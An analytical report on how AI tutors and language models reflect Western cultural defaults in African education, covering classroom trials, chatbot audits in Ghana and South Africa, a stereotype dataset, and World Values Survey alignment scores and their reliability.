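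The shortage of such remarks does not show that Gemini suited Port Loko well. The focus groups discussed lesson planning, classroom supervision and Gemini in general, so a teacher who had noticed an odd example may have had no reason to mention it. Teachers also saw only part of what Gemini wrote. Five complained that it gave different examples to different pupils, and one recalled the class objecting, "That's not what I have on my tab."

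The lack of data also does not show that the tutors were biased. The prompts that mentioned Sierra Leone or southern Nigeria may have worked well, and most of the teachers in Port Loko who spoke about Gemini liked it.

### Where a worldview can enter mathematics

A mathematics tutor can convey a worldview through the stories it has to put numbers into, even though 20 per cent of 900 is 180 everywhere. An American tutor might teach percentages through a restaurant tip, and a pupil in Port Loko would first have to learn about tipping. A tutor could instead have Fatmata buy a bag of rice for 900 leones and sell it for 1,080. But if Fatmata gives some of the rice to her sister's family, the tutor has to decide whether to call that a loss.

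A tutor also has to choose units of measurement. If it measures rice in pounds, pupils have to do an unnecessary conversion. Many market traders in Sierra Leone sell rice by the cup, which is a different size from the cup in American recipes. But a tutor that used the traders' cups would leave pupils less prepared for an examination in kilograms.

Praise shows pupils what to admire, so it matters whether an AI tutor praises the correct answer, the effort or the help one pupil gave another. When a class claps, everyone learns who answered well, but praise on a tablet reaches only the two pupils sharing the device.

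Rori's makers later added a conversation about what makes a good learner, described in *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System* (Levonian and Henkel, 2024). Before users practised mathematics, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 taught them about "growth mindset". The American psychologist Carol Dweck popularised this idea that people can develop their abilities through effort. The tutor first asked whether pupils agreed that "being smart is a choice you make, not the way you are". It compared the brain to a muscle and asked for something they had learned to do well. Between February and May 2024, 8,168 people using Rori outside school had this conversation, so it played no part in the 2023 results.

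The message is encouraging, and practice does help, but a pupil in Liberia whose school has no mathematics teacher could reasonably reply that being good at mathematics is not entirely a choice. Levonian and Henkel checked the conversations for offensive content and found almost none from GPT-3.5. They screened for categories such as harassment, hate, violence and sexual content, so a one-sided view of success would have passed. They also raise the harder case of a pupil who asks whether it is okay to get pregnant before marriage, but do not settle how a tutor should reply.

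In Guided Learning, a good learner is someone who explains their reasoning and says what they don't understand. One teacher in Sierra Leone found lessons with the tool hard to manage because pupils called for help "from all angles", whereas in normal lessons everyone listened to the teacher. However, nine teachers welcomed the more active participation.

AI tutors may also assume that pupils should work alone, but the trials do not show a clear split between Western and African methods. Pupils using Rori studied independently in schools run by a Ghana-based network, while Google told teachers to put pupils in pairs. Four of the teachers in Sierra Leone would have preferred each child to have a device.

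### Writing suggestions and Indian adults

The closest evidence that a model's defaults can influence its users comes from India, not Africa. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indian and 58 American adults online for *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. Each participant wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly selected participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed, and could accept them by pressing Tab.

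The suggestions were often Western. Pizza and sushi were among the most commonly suggested foods, and Christmas was the most commonly suggested festival. The model supplied 53 per cent of the text in Indian participants' essays, compared with 42 per cent in Americans' essays. Indian participants also edited suggestions in more of their essays, and each suggestion they accepted saved them less time than it saved Americans.

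With the suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans in both style and content. Some described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. The model adapted once a text mentioned something Indian, so its defaults probably mattered most in the first few words. A pupil in Benin City who asks for help with an essay on "my favourite festival" is in a similar position until they mention Igue, the Benin kingdom's annual festival.

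Agarwal and colleagues compared essays, so the experiment does not show whether anyone came to like Christmas more or Diwali less. They cite an earlier study in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's own views. The Indian participants were adults, most of them graduates, doing paid tasks on an international website. They may have accepted suggestions more readily than pupils would, because they benefited from finishing quickly, or less readily, if they were more confident writers. A tutor also usually answers questions instead of completing sentences. The experiment makes it plausible that AI help would move Nigerian pupils' essays in a similar direction, but it gives no reliable estimate of how far.

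### A scoring method from Nepal

African trials could adapt a method from a study in Nepal that measures what a tutor writes, which is easier than measuring its influence. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* tested four models on science and mathematics questions from government-approved textbooks for grades 5 to 10. People who knew the curriculum marked each answer as a pass or fail on seven criteria, including factual correctness, clarity, a correct solution and the local relevance of its examples. Answers with generic or Western examples failed on local relevance.

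On local relevance, GPT-4o passed 98 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 95 per cent, while two Chinese models, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, passed 90 and 80 per cent of the time. A maker's location is a poor guide to how well its model will suit a neighbouring country. Kimi K2 did worst in grade 5 mathematics, where 39 per cent of its answers failed. Marking the criteria separately was useful because Kimi K2 reached the correct solution 95 per cent of the time but explained it clearly only 78 per cent of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may do better.

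The relevance scores probably overstate how well the models did. One of the sample questions asks for an explanation of photosynthesis using plants from the Terai, Nepal's southern lowlands, and another gives a loan in Nepalese rupees. A model that follows such a question will use a local example. The criterion also rewards surface localisation, since an answer can pass just by mentioning buying *momos* (dumplings) in Kathmandu, whatever it assumes about money or family. The study does not report how many questions it used or how many people marked the answers, so it is hard to judge how reliable the smaller differences are.

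A Sierra Leone version could begin with the conversations Google already has. Two teachers from Port Loko could independently mark a random sample of Gemini's messages, with one criterion for names, places and units and another for what the message presents as sensible or admirable. They would need a third option for messages that call for no local example, because mentioning cassava does not improve an explanation of negative numbers. Comparing lessons whose prompts mentioned Sierra Leone with lessons whose prompts did not would give a first idea of whether the instruction given to teachers worked, although the teachers who followed it may also have differed in other ways.

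The same markers should look at examples from ordinary lessons and textbooks in the comparison classes. If a textbook in Port Loko already teaches percentages through shop discounts, a tutor that does the same has brought in nothing new. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, announced that Google would run similar trials in other countries. Those trials could include this marking and a survey of pupils' views from the start.

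## Two audits of chatbot answers, on seasons in Ghana and names in South Africa

An audit tests a system from the outside. The researcher sends the same request several times with one detail changed, then compares the replies. Economists have long used audits to detect discrimination by employers. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published a study in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs under typically white or typically Black names. Employers called back about 50 per cent more often when the name was typically white.

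In a chatbot audit, the researcher changes a detail such as a name, country or language and looks at what the answers include and leave out. Researchers can count employers' calls in a hiring audit, but somebody has to interpret a chatbot's story or explanation, and two readers may disagree about what it implies.

Two audits of this kind deal with education in Africa. One reported an unsuitable answer about the seasons in Ghana. The other found stereotyped stories about South Africans, and answers about development that left out African schools of thought. These faults need different tests. An answer key can catch a wrong fact, but detecting a stereotype requires comparing many stories, and detecting an omission requires first deciding what the answer should have covered.

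### Seasons in Ghana

In *Generative AI and digital neocolonialism in global education* (2026), Nyaaba, Wright and Choi describe testing two leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5, between March and May 2024. They asked "what seasons are there in a year?", and both models listed the four seasons of Europe and North America. Tamale, in northern Ghana, has one rainy season and one dry season. Southern Ghana usually has two rainy periods, a long one from about April to July and a shorter one from about September to November, so the common correction that West Africa has two seasons is also a simplification.

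The article's abstract and main text describe the seasons test differently. In the abstract, Gemini gave the same four seasons when the researchers asked about the United States and about Ghana. The main text mentions only a general question about seasons, apparently sent from both countries. Gemini's answer was a factual error if the prompt named Ghana. Otherwise it was a Western default, and Gemini might have described Ghana's seasons correctly if asked about them.

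Nyaaba and colleagues treat the answer as an example of "digital neocolonialism", in which a few mostly Western companies control technology and data in ways that repeat colonial inequalities. They divide digital neocolonialism into six dimensions and illustrate each.

| Dimension | What the researchers looked at | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Western curriculum ideologies | The seasons in a year | Four seasons from both models |
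| Cultural imperialism | Pictures of transport in the United States and in Balochistan, a province of Pakistan | American transport looked far more advanced |
| Pedagogical control | A lesson plan introducing environmental science | A computer or tablet for every pupil |
| Language marginalisation | "God is good" in Gurune, a language of northern Ghana, and the word for weather in Brahui, a language of Balochistan | Little help with Gurune and no word in Brahui |
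| Racial and ethnic underrepresentation | A picture of a "human robot" | A figure that the researchers saw as white |
| Access inequity | The price of the advanced versions | Over $20 a month |

Some of the examples reveal more about African classrooms than others. Two come from Pakistan. The price is an obstacle for a teacher in Bolgatanga, but it is not evidence about what the models write. The lesson plan is more relevant, since a school without computers could not use it. But the prompt apparently did not mention a country or the school's equipment, and a teacher could fix the problem by adding a sentence about either.

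The researchers also discuss an earlier study's pictures of a "wealthy African man and his house" and his European equivalent. They object that the African picture did not look like a rich man's home, and suggest it could have shown either a modern house with cars or a large traditional one with livestock, family and workers. Rich people in Dakar, Kigali and rural Lesotho live in very different houses, so a prompt that says only "African" almost forces the model to generalise about the whole continent.

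Nyaaba and colleagues deliberately kept their prompts generic because they assumed that most teachers and pupils would write them that way. That is a sensible reason, but the way they selected examples is a problem. In the preprint, *Generative AI and Digital Neocolonialism in Global Education* (2024), they called the work a perspective paper and said they had picked the examples "to corroborate and contextualize" points from earlier literature. The journal version presents the same examples as findings. The examples show that such answers could occur in 2024, but not how often, because nobody knows how many other prompts produced unobjectionable answers.

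The seasons example has since reached a much larger audience. iAfrica, a news site, repeated it in a summary of a critique on the website of UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency. By then, a result from two models in the spring of 2024 had become a present-tense claim about what ChatGPT and Gemini do.

Both companies have replaced those models several times, and no one seems to have published a repeat on current ones. A researcher could do one in an afternoon by putting the general question to each model fifty times from an empty account, then asking about Ghana, Accra and Tamale by name, and marking the answers against the seasons that Ghana's meteorological agency describes. If a model answered "four seasons" only to the general question, the remedy would be to state the pupil's location in the system prompt. If it was also wrong about Tamale, the tutor would need access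 to the relevant page of a geography textbook.

Newer research suggests that defaults of this kind persist but vary by subject. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, mostly defaulted to an English-speaking culture when the prompt named none. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared default answers, from prompts that named no culture, with answers for the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil. On the subject of time, the default answers were closer to the American ones than to the Indian or Brazilian ones. On success, they were closer to the Japanese answers than to the American ones, and on family there was no clear difference. A model's answer about seasons therefore does not reliably predict how it will write about marriage or work. None of these comparisons included an African country.

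### Twelve names and two story openings

The South African audit is more recent and more systematic. For *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) sent 112 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot between September 2025 and February 2026, mostly using the free versions. Ninety-six of the prompts asked for the rest of a story, one for each combination of twelve names, two openings and four chatbots. The character either "got out of bed and..." or collected a matric certificate, South Africa's school-leaving qualification, and couldn't wait to tell the family. An AI tutor also has to invent details about a character when a teacher in Durban asks for a reading passage about a girl called Nomfundo.

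Many of the stories about characters with Black African names were set in or near townships, the areas on the edges of cities where apartheid confined Black South Africans, and featured money worries and families who had made sacrifices. ChatGPT gave Mthokozisi Sithole a notebook with lists of goals that "sometimes felt impossibly big", and gave Schalk, whose name suggests an Afrikaner man, a timetable that ran from thanking his teachers to joining the engineering society. Grok's Schalk had a full bursary to study mechanical engineering at Stellenbosch. Grok's Nompilo Tshuma felt a "familiar weight in her chest", and her story centred on a text message from a former lover.

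The characters are all likeable, and a teacher who read only one of these stories would probably see nothing wrong with it. McKenna and Tshuma object to the pattern across the stories, in which Black characters face hardships while white characters pursue goals. They saw a similar division between the sexes, with the stories focusing on women's feelings and relationships but on men's plans. Fathers were nearly always stoic, while mothers wept and hugged. In the stories about Black men, the father was often dead or missing.

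The quoted contrasts may not be due to names alone, because the stories seem to follow different openings. Schalk's bursary and timetable fit the certificate opening, while Mthokozisi straightening his sheets and Nompilo listening to a rooster seem to fit the other one. Someone who has just finished school has an obvious reason to plan the next year, whatever their name. A fair comparison would use Schalk's and Nompilo's stories from the certificate opening. The pattern may well be consistent across the outputs, as McKenna and Tshuma say, but they give no counts for either opening.

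The names also differ in more than race. All three Afrikaner names belong to men, which makes it hard to separate race from sex. Some characters have surnames and others do not. Nompilo Tshuma's surname is common in Zimbabwe, which may explain why she wants to escape Harare in one story. Trevino Naidoo, the only Indian South African name, does not appear in the findings.

McKenna also tried her own name, Sioux McKenna. ChatGPT first put the character in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park, with a mysterious man and a secret meeting. When McKenna repeated the prompt while logged in as herself, the character became a higher education researcher in Makhanda, the South African town where she works, and drank rooibos tea. A tutor with information about where a pupil lives may therefore write very different stories from one without it. Likewise, an auditor who uses a personal account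 may be measuring what information the chatbot has about its user.

It is also unclear what the stories should have looked like. Many South African pupils live in townships, and many grow up without their father at home, so a story that includes either can be realistic. If a tutor gave every character a bursary and a house in the suburbs, it would treat all names equally, but its stories would describe few pupils' lives.

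The family scenes can also be read in more than one way. In one, Mthokozisi makes his bed as his grandmother taught him. Someone who shares Mhlambi's view of Ubuntu might welcome a character whose family is part of who he is. McKenna and Tshuma, who also draw on Mhlambi, argue instead that the models portray African family life from an individualist viewpoint, as a burden or a charming oddity. But if a story with strong family ties counts as a stereotype and one without them counts as Western, no story could pass. The researchers would need to set a rule for telling respect from condescension before reading the stories.

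A tutor's developer could look for the same pattern by generating several hundred reading passages for each name and counting how often the character is poor, has lost a father or has a definite plan. Correcting a single passage would achieve little. The developer could instead have the model write about an unnamed pupil and add the name afterwards with software, so that the name cannot shape the plot. This would probably also remove local details, such as Mthokozisi whispering encouragement to himself in isiZulu.

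### Whose theories of development appeared

The other sixteen prompts were four questions put to each chatbot: how the "developed world" differs from the "underdeveloped world", how African countries can achieve development, what developing countries need, and how aid organisations should work in African countries.

The answers followed mainstream development economics. They compared countries by income, infrastructure, life expectancy and literacy, and recommended better governance, education, technology and more varied economies. On aid, all four chatbots favoured local ownership and training for local staff. ChatGPT called terms such as "underdeveloped" problematic but kept using them.

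None of the answers explained the theory that colonial extraction created underdevelopment, which the Guyanese historian Walter Rodney made famous in *How Europe Underdeveloped Africa* (1972). McKenna and Tshuma also found no mention of the Egyptian economist Samir Amin, the Nigerian political scientist Claude Ake or Nyerere's Ujamaa. The Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo, who wrote *Dead Aid*, appeared in one of the sixteen answers, where Claude cited her only to show that people disagree about aid. The answers mentioned women mainly as a means to growth and never drew on African feminists such as the Ugandan legal scholar Sylvia Tamale.

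Every sentence in such an answer could be true, leaving a fact-checker nothing to correct. McKenna and Tshuma accept that the models can write about African thinkers when asked, so the problem isn't simply a lack of knowledge. The models left these thinkers out of answers to ordinary questions, so the problem also lies in what they prioritize. An auditor could confirm this with a follow-up prompt such as "Which African scholars have written about this, and what did they argue?"

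The audit lacks a comparison with Western thinkers, because McKenna and Tshuma do not report how many of them the answers named. A short list of policies that cites nobody leaves out the American economist Jeffrey Sachs as well as Samir Amin. A fairer audit would count ideas instead of names, and would include Western schools of thought along with African ones. Scorers would still have to make judgements. The answers briefly acknowledged colonialism, for example, and scorers would have to decide how much more they needed to say before it counted as Rodney's theory.

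Somebody also has to decide which ideas belong on the list. Rodney was a Marxist who wanted African countries to break with capitalism, while Moyo wants their governments to replace aid with trade, investment and borrowing on the bond markets, so adding one of them to an answer would not make it represent African thought. For a school tutor, the best starting point is probably the syllabus. Ghanaian history and economics teachers, for instance, could list the explanations a good answer should cover at each level, including those they disagree about. The tutor's makers could then supply suitable readings or instruct it to present competing explanations. A twelve-year-old does not need a list of nine theorists, but can understand that people disagree about how far colonial rule caused today's poverty.

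### A stronger audit

McKenna and Tshuma call their study exploratory and its findings "analytically suggestive rather than definitive". The total of 112 stories implies that each combination of name, opening and chatbot produced only one. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so a second run could have given Nompilo the bursary and Schalk the former lover. The racial pattern is based on about 40 stories with Black African names and 24 with Afrikaner ones. McKenna and Tshuma also interpreted the stories themselves, knowing which name each one contained and guided by theories that predict bias. They acknowledge this and describe themselves as one white and one Black academic with no "view from nowhere". Nyaaba and colleagues interpreted their own screenshots in much the same way.

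A stronger audit would use more names and repeat each prompt. Researchers could ask South Africans what race, sex and social class they associate with each name, then choose ten full names for each of four groups (Black women, Black men, white women and white men). With two openings, four chatbots and twenty runs of each prompt, this would produce 6,400 stories. The researchers would use empty accounts and record the version of each model so that others could repeat the work.

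After software removed the names, two South African readers would code the stories by answering fixed questions, such as whether the character has a definite plan for the next year, whether the family is short of money and whether the father is present. A phrase in isiZulu or a mention of Stellenbosch would still give hints, so the readers should also guess which group each name came from. If they guessed no better than chance, the concealment worked. The researchers would also report how often the two readers agreed.

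Suppose 70 per cent of characters with white names had a definite plan, compared with 45 per cent of those with Black names. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers could use a permutation test, which *Metaphors We Compute By* used to compare cultures. They would randomly reassign the names to the two groups thousands of times and recalculate the gap each time. If fewer than one in a hundred shuffles produced a gap of at least 25 points, chance would be an unlikely explanation. They should shuffle whole names, not single stories, because one unusual name could affect all 160 of its stories.

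Tests of a model's default assumptions can also compare its answers with chance. *Common to Whom?* (2026) asked models about customs that differ between five regions of India, without naming a region. Random choice would select each region's custom about 20 per cent of the time, but the models chose Central India's 24.7 to 28.8 per cent of the time and mostly neglected those of the west and east. A Ghanaian version could offer customs from Tamale, Kumasi and Ho and record which ones a model chooses when the question mentions only Ghana.

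### Stereotypes collected in four African countries

An auditor also needs to know which stereotypes to look for. McKenna and Tshuma could rely on their knowledge of South Africa, but someone working from California might test only for prejudices familiar there. For *SAFARI*, the source of the endorsement rates in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa mentioned earlier, Google researchers and two African organisations asked local people. Interviewers telephoned 410 adults in those three countries and Nigeria, using the language each person preferred. They asked each person to name up to fifteen stereotypes they knew and to say how common and offensive each one was.

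The resulting dataset contains 3,534 stereotypes in English and 3,206 in fifteen other languages, including Twi, Dagbani, Igbo, Kikuyu and Zulu. More than half of the English entries, 1,919, are about ethnic groups, and 1,034 are about gender. Others would be hard for an outsider to guess. For example, Ghanaians supplied three quarters of the 327 stereotypes about professions, including that police officers are corrupt and nurses are unprofessional.

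To measure whether a model endorsed stereotypes, the researchers gave it two sentences, one containing a trait and the other a group, and checked whether it inferred one from the other. For instance, "A lazy person bought a coat" does not imply that a Mijikenda person bought one. A model that infers this has applied a stereotype that Kenyans reported about the Mijikenda, who live mainly on the coast.

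The models endorsed stereotypes more often in the local language than in English in 17 of 24 comparisons, including all twelve for Ghana and Nigeria. An audit in English alone could therefore miss much of the problem for a pupil who writes in Akan or Hausa. In Kenya, five of the six models endorsed stereotypes more often in English. Newer models were not always better. In English, Gemini 3 Pro had a higher rate than Gemini 2.5 for all four countries, with 21 per cent compared with 9 per cent for Ghana. The faults in Nyaaba's tests may therefore remain in newer models.

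Auditors can use this list to write down predictions before they read any stories. Many entries associate the Ewe in Ghana with witchcraft, and the Kikuyu in Kenya with money. An auditor could request stories about pupils with Ewe, Akan and Dagomba names and count how often magic appears in each group, or check whether stories portray Kikuyu shopkeepers as greedier than others.

Interviewers wrote down all the survey answers in English except those in Swahili, and linguists translated them back. The interviewers noticed that the English often sounded less offensive than the original. The survey missed people without a phone and everyone under eighteen, so the dataset may not include what pupils in Accra or Nairobi call each other at school. It also leaves out many smaller ethnic groups, so a model could pass every item while still repeating prejudices about them.

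## Comparing models with the World Values Survey

McKenna and Tshuma had to decide for themselves what a fair story about a South African pupil would look like. A values survey gives researchers a firmer basis for comparison, because thousands of people in a country have already answered its questions. Researchers ask the model the same questions and measure how far its answers are from those people's answers.

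Most of these studies use the World Values Survey, an international research programme that has asked adults about family, religion, work, politics and trust since 1981. The latest complete wave, the seventh, took place mainly between 2017 and 2022. Its dataset includes eight African countries: Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Libya, Morocco, Nigeria, Tunisia and Zimbabwe. Half of them are in North Africa, and Ghana, Sierra Leone and South Africa are missing. An eighth wave began in January 2024. It is expected to continue until the end of 2028, according to *Tracking the Pulse of the People* (Alexander, 2022), a project page that now includes a final report. The new wave will add South Africa, where interviewers spoke to 4,000 adults in seven languages in late 2024.

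Afrobarometer, an African research network, would fill many of the gaps. It surveyed 38 African countries in 2024 and 2025 and hopes to reach up to 40 in 2026 and 2027, according to African Wireless Communications' *Afrobarometer launches Round 11 data collection* (2026). Its questions are mainly about democracy, public services and the economy. The answers would show whether a tutor's account of government matches what Ghanaians think, but would reveal less about how Ghanaians want to raise children.

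Researchers who compare Kenya with the United States prefer the World Values Survey to regional surveys. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) explain in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* that regional surveys differ in their questions, sampling and dates, which makes comparisons between continents unreliable. This is not a problem for a Ghanaian ministry that only wants to know how well a tutor fits Ghana.

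Both surveys interview adults, not pupils. According to its documentation, the World Values Survey's 2018 sample in Nigeria consisted of people aged eighteen and over. A fifteen-year-old in Kano today was about seven then, so even a model that matched the Nigerian data perfectly would reflect the values of her parents' and grandparents' generations.

### Turning answers into a score

In an invented example, interviewers in one country ask adults whether children should always obey their parents. 60 per cent strongly agree, 25 per cent agree, 10 per cent disagree and 5 per cent strongly disagree. A researcher then asks a model the same question a hundred times and gets 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent for the same four answers, in that order.

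The Wasserstein distance, W, measures how different the two sets of percentages are. If each set is a hundred bricks in four piles, one for each option, W is the smallest average number of steps per brick needed to turn the model's piles into the people's. Moving a brick from "agree" to "strongly agree" takes one step, and from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" takes three. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) uses this measure because many alternatives ignore the order of the options.

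To calculate W, keep a running total of each set of percentages and add up the gaps between the totals.

| Option | People (%) | Model (%) | People, running total | Model, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 60 | 10 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Agree | 25 | 20 | 85 | 30 | 55 |
| Disagree | 10 | 30 | 95 | 60 | 35 |
| Strongly disagree | 5 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 140 percentage points, so W = 1.40. If a question has N options, no brick can move more than N − 1 steps. Dividing by N − 1 therefore puts questions with different numbers of options on the same scale, and the score for a whole survey is:

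alignment = the average over all questions of 1 − W/(N − 1)

The model's score on this question is 1 − 1.40/3, or 0.53. A score of 1 would mean that the model's percentages were identical to the people's.

A model can score well on this formula without reflecting any disagreement among the people surveyed. One that always picks "agree" has a W of 0.80 and scores 0.73, much better than the first model. One that always picks "strongly agree" scores 0.80, even though two in five adults chose something else. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite earlier research which found that much of the apparent match between models and populations comes from picking the majority's answer. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), which covers Nigeria and Morocco among other countries, describes a trade-off between matching a population and preserving its diversity.

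A score also means little without a human comparison. If adults in a neighbouring country split 50/30/15/5 on the same question, they would score 0.95, and the model's 0.80 would look less impressive.

### GPT models on a map of values

The best-known comparison is now mainly of historical interest. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared OpenAI's models with surveys from 107 countries and territories. The 2024 journal version extended the comparison to five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The work used ten questions, including whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing.

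The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had already used these questions to place countries on a map. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, gender equality and taking part in public life. The other runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular ones. Tao and colleagues put the models on the same map and measured each model's distance from each country. The map uses national averages, so a country split between two extremes can land on the same spot as one where everybody holds moderate views.

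When the prompt named no country, all five models' answers were close to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95) were among the countries farthest from it. Ghana is not in the survey's seventh wave, so the comparison used older answers from Ghana.

Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. With the GPT-4 models, this improved the match for 71 to 81 per cent of countries, and it reduced GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. GPT-4o's answers moved much closer to Jordan's, with the distance falling from 4.10 to 0.36, but further from Finland's, with the distance rising from 0.20 to 2.43.

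Training may have created part of the original lean. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) examined nine openly available models at different stages of training. After pretraining, the models agreed more with Nigerian survey answers than with American ones, but after the later stages they agreed more with the American answers. Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest that the shift happened during fine-tuning.

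### Newer results for African countries

Studies published in 2025 still found that models matched several African countries poorly. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) tested seven models against 64 countries. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele's summary, the models matched the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland best, and Egypt and Libya were among the four they matched worst.

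Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, tested ten American and Chinese models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, with a different questionnaire, by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Even when the researchers told the models which country to represent, the answers tended towards the world average. To account for this, the researchers divided each country's distance from the world average by the models' distance from that country. A program that gave the world average for every country would score 1. The United States scored 1.99, Egypt 0.80 and Tanzania 0.69. So when the models answered as Tanzanians, their answers were further from those of actual Tanzanians than the world average was. Current models may do better.

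The most recent comparison is more favourable to the models. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested four recent models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude Opus 4.8, on 40 countries, including Egypt, Morocco, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. It used Inglehart and Welzel's ten questions but a different scale from Tao's. When the prompt named no country, the models were 0.49 to 0.62 away from the countries' real positions. Guessing the centre of the map every time would have been more accurate, since the average country lies 0.40 from it. When the prompt named the country, the distance fell to between 0.15 and 0.24. At least four of the five largest errors were for countries in East and Southeast Asia, so Africa was not the models' weakest region on this test.

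Even with the country named, GPT-5.5, Claude and Qwen still showed some of the earlier bias, placing countries closer to the self-expression end than the survey did. Gemini showed no clear bias in that direction. A tutor with this bias might overestimate how much a Nigerian family values independence in its children.

The models' answers about each country were also out of date. On average, Gemini's answers fitted a survey from 4.5 years before the latest one, and Claude's fitted one from 7.0 years before it. If Nigeria is typical, Claude's answers about the country may reflect its values in the early 2010s. Zimbabwe's values moved in one direction and then turned back around 2012. Claude's answers turned back at the right time but moved only 19 per cent as far as Zimbabweans' answers did.

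Accuracy also depends on the subject of the question. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 survey questions to four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The countries included Kenya, in English, and Egypt and Morocco, in Arabic. When asked to predict how someone from a given country would answer, the models improved most on religion. They improved less, or not at all, on trust in institutions and some questions about democracy. The models seem to have learned roughly that Egypt and Kenya are religious countries, but that does not help a tutor explain to a pupil in Nairobi why people trust one public institution and not another.

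Wedgwood and colleagues also tested Jais, a small model built for Arabic. When it predicted answers for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, it did worse on average than when no country was named, while all four larger models did better. Designing a model for a region evidently does not guarantee that it will predict the region's opinions well, although Jais's small size may explain much of the gap.

### Why the scores are unreliable

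A model's survey score is useful only if it reflects the model and not the details of the test. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions with survey answers from 15 countries, of which only Nigeria was African. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the typical spread between countries.

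Khan and colleagues also revisited a claim that GPT-4o values people's lives differently depending on their nationality. When they forced the model to prefer one country's people to another's, it ranked the countries. When they added a "no preference" option, the model chose it every time. A forced choice can produce a prejudice that the model would not otherwise express.

They also found that when very few cultural dimensions were used to predict a model's overall cultural profile, the prediction was close to chance, and the same was true for people. This weakens any conclusion drawn from a short questionnaire. A tutor whose answers match those of Kenyans on ten questions about authority, religion and tolerance may still give advice about money that few Kenyans would find familiar.

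How researchers collect a model's answers also matters. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared four small models with the United States and several other countries, none of them African. Libovický prompted the models either for a score alone or for an explanation followed by a score, and also compared the most probable answer with samples of the varied answers a user would see.

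In two tests, the model Mistral gave an explanation before each answer. Its sampled answers differed from Americans' answers by 0.022, on a measure where zero is a perfect match, while its most probable answers differed by 0.188. For comparison, Germans and Iranians differed by 0.069. The same model could therefore look very similar to Americans or very different from them, depending on how its answers were selected, a technical setting that many readers would never notice.

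Libovický also checked whether opinions were correlated in the models as they are in people. In many societies, for example, people who want a larger role for religion are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Mistral's sampled answers matched American averages well, but the correlations between them differed from the American ones far more than those of any two countries in the study differed from each other.

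Multiple-choice questions can also make models seem closer to local behaviour than they are, since the models in Arif and colleagues' study matched it less well in free text. Survey questions can also produce evasive replies. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) found that a small Llama model refused up to 30 per cent of survey questions, and that 40 per cent of a Qwen model's answers were a five or six out of ten.

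Dang and colleagues turned the survey questions into dilemmas instead. The question about how important religion is, for example, became a case in which a company wants to replace religious holidays with days of the employee's choice, and the model had to support or oppose the plan. They also gave the survey questions and the dilemmas to 65 people in Vietnam, whose answers to the two were clearly related on only six of the ten topics. So people also show some of the gap between opinions in the abstract and decisions in a particular case.

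Pupils rarely ask a tutor survey questions, such as how important obedience is on a scale from one to ten. A pupil in Mombasa might instead ask for help with a letter telling her father that she wants to study in Nairobi. Whether the tutor suggests beginning with an apology or with her ambitions would reveal more about its worldview than its rating of obedience would.

### What defenders of the method can answer

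Repetition deals with some of the instability. Tao and colleagues used ten versions of their prompt for most models and saw no systematic effect from any particular wording. Daryani and colleagues asked the models to estimate the percentage for every option, repeated each question ten times and averaged the results. They cite evidence from Liu, Kaneko and Chu that such estimates barely change when the prompt is reworded, with a correlation above 0.96 between estimates from the original and altered prompts. Daryani and colleagues also cite research showing that stated percentages match public opinion better than repeated single answers do.

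This reply defends the measurements convincingly, but it changes what they measure. A model's ability to state what percentage of Nigerians would choose each answer shows cultural knowledge, but not what the model will treat as normal when a Nigerian pupil asks for advice. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe research in which models could state a group's opinions but often failed to reproduce them when answering as its members. In Wedgwood and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 also came much closer to survey answers when it predicted what someone from a country would say than when the user mentioned being from there. A pupil's conversation with a tutor is more like the second situation.

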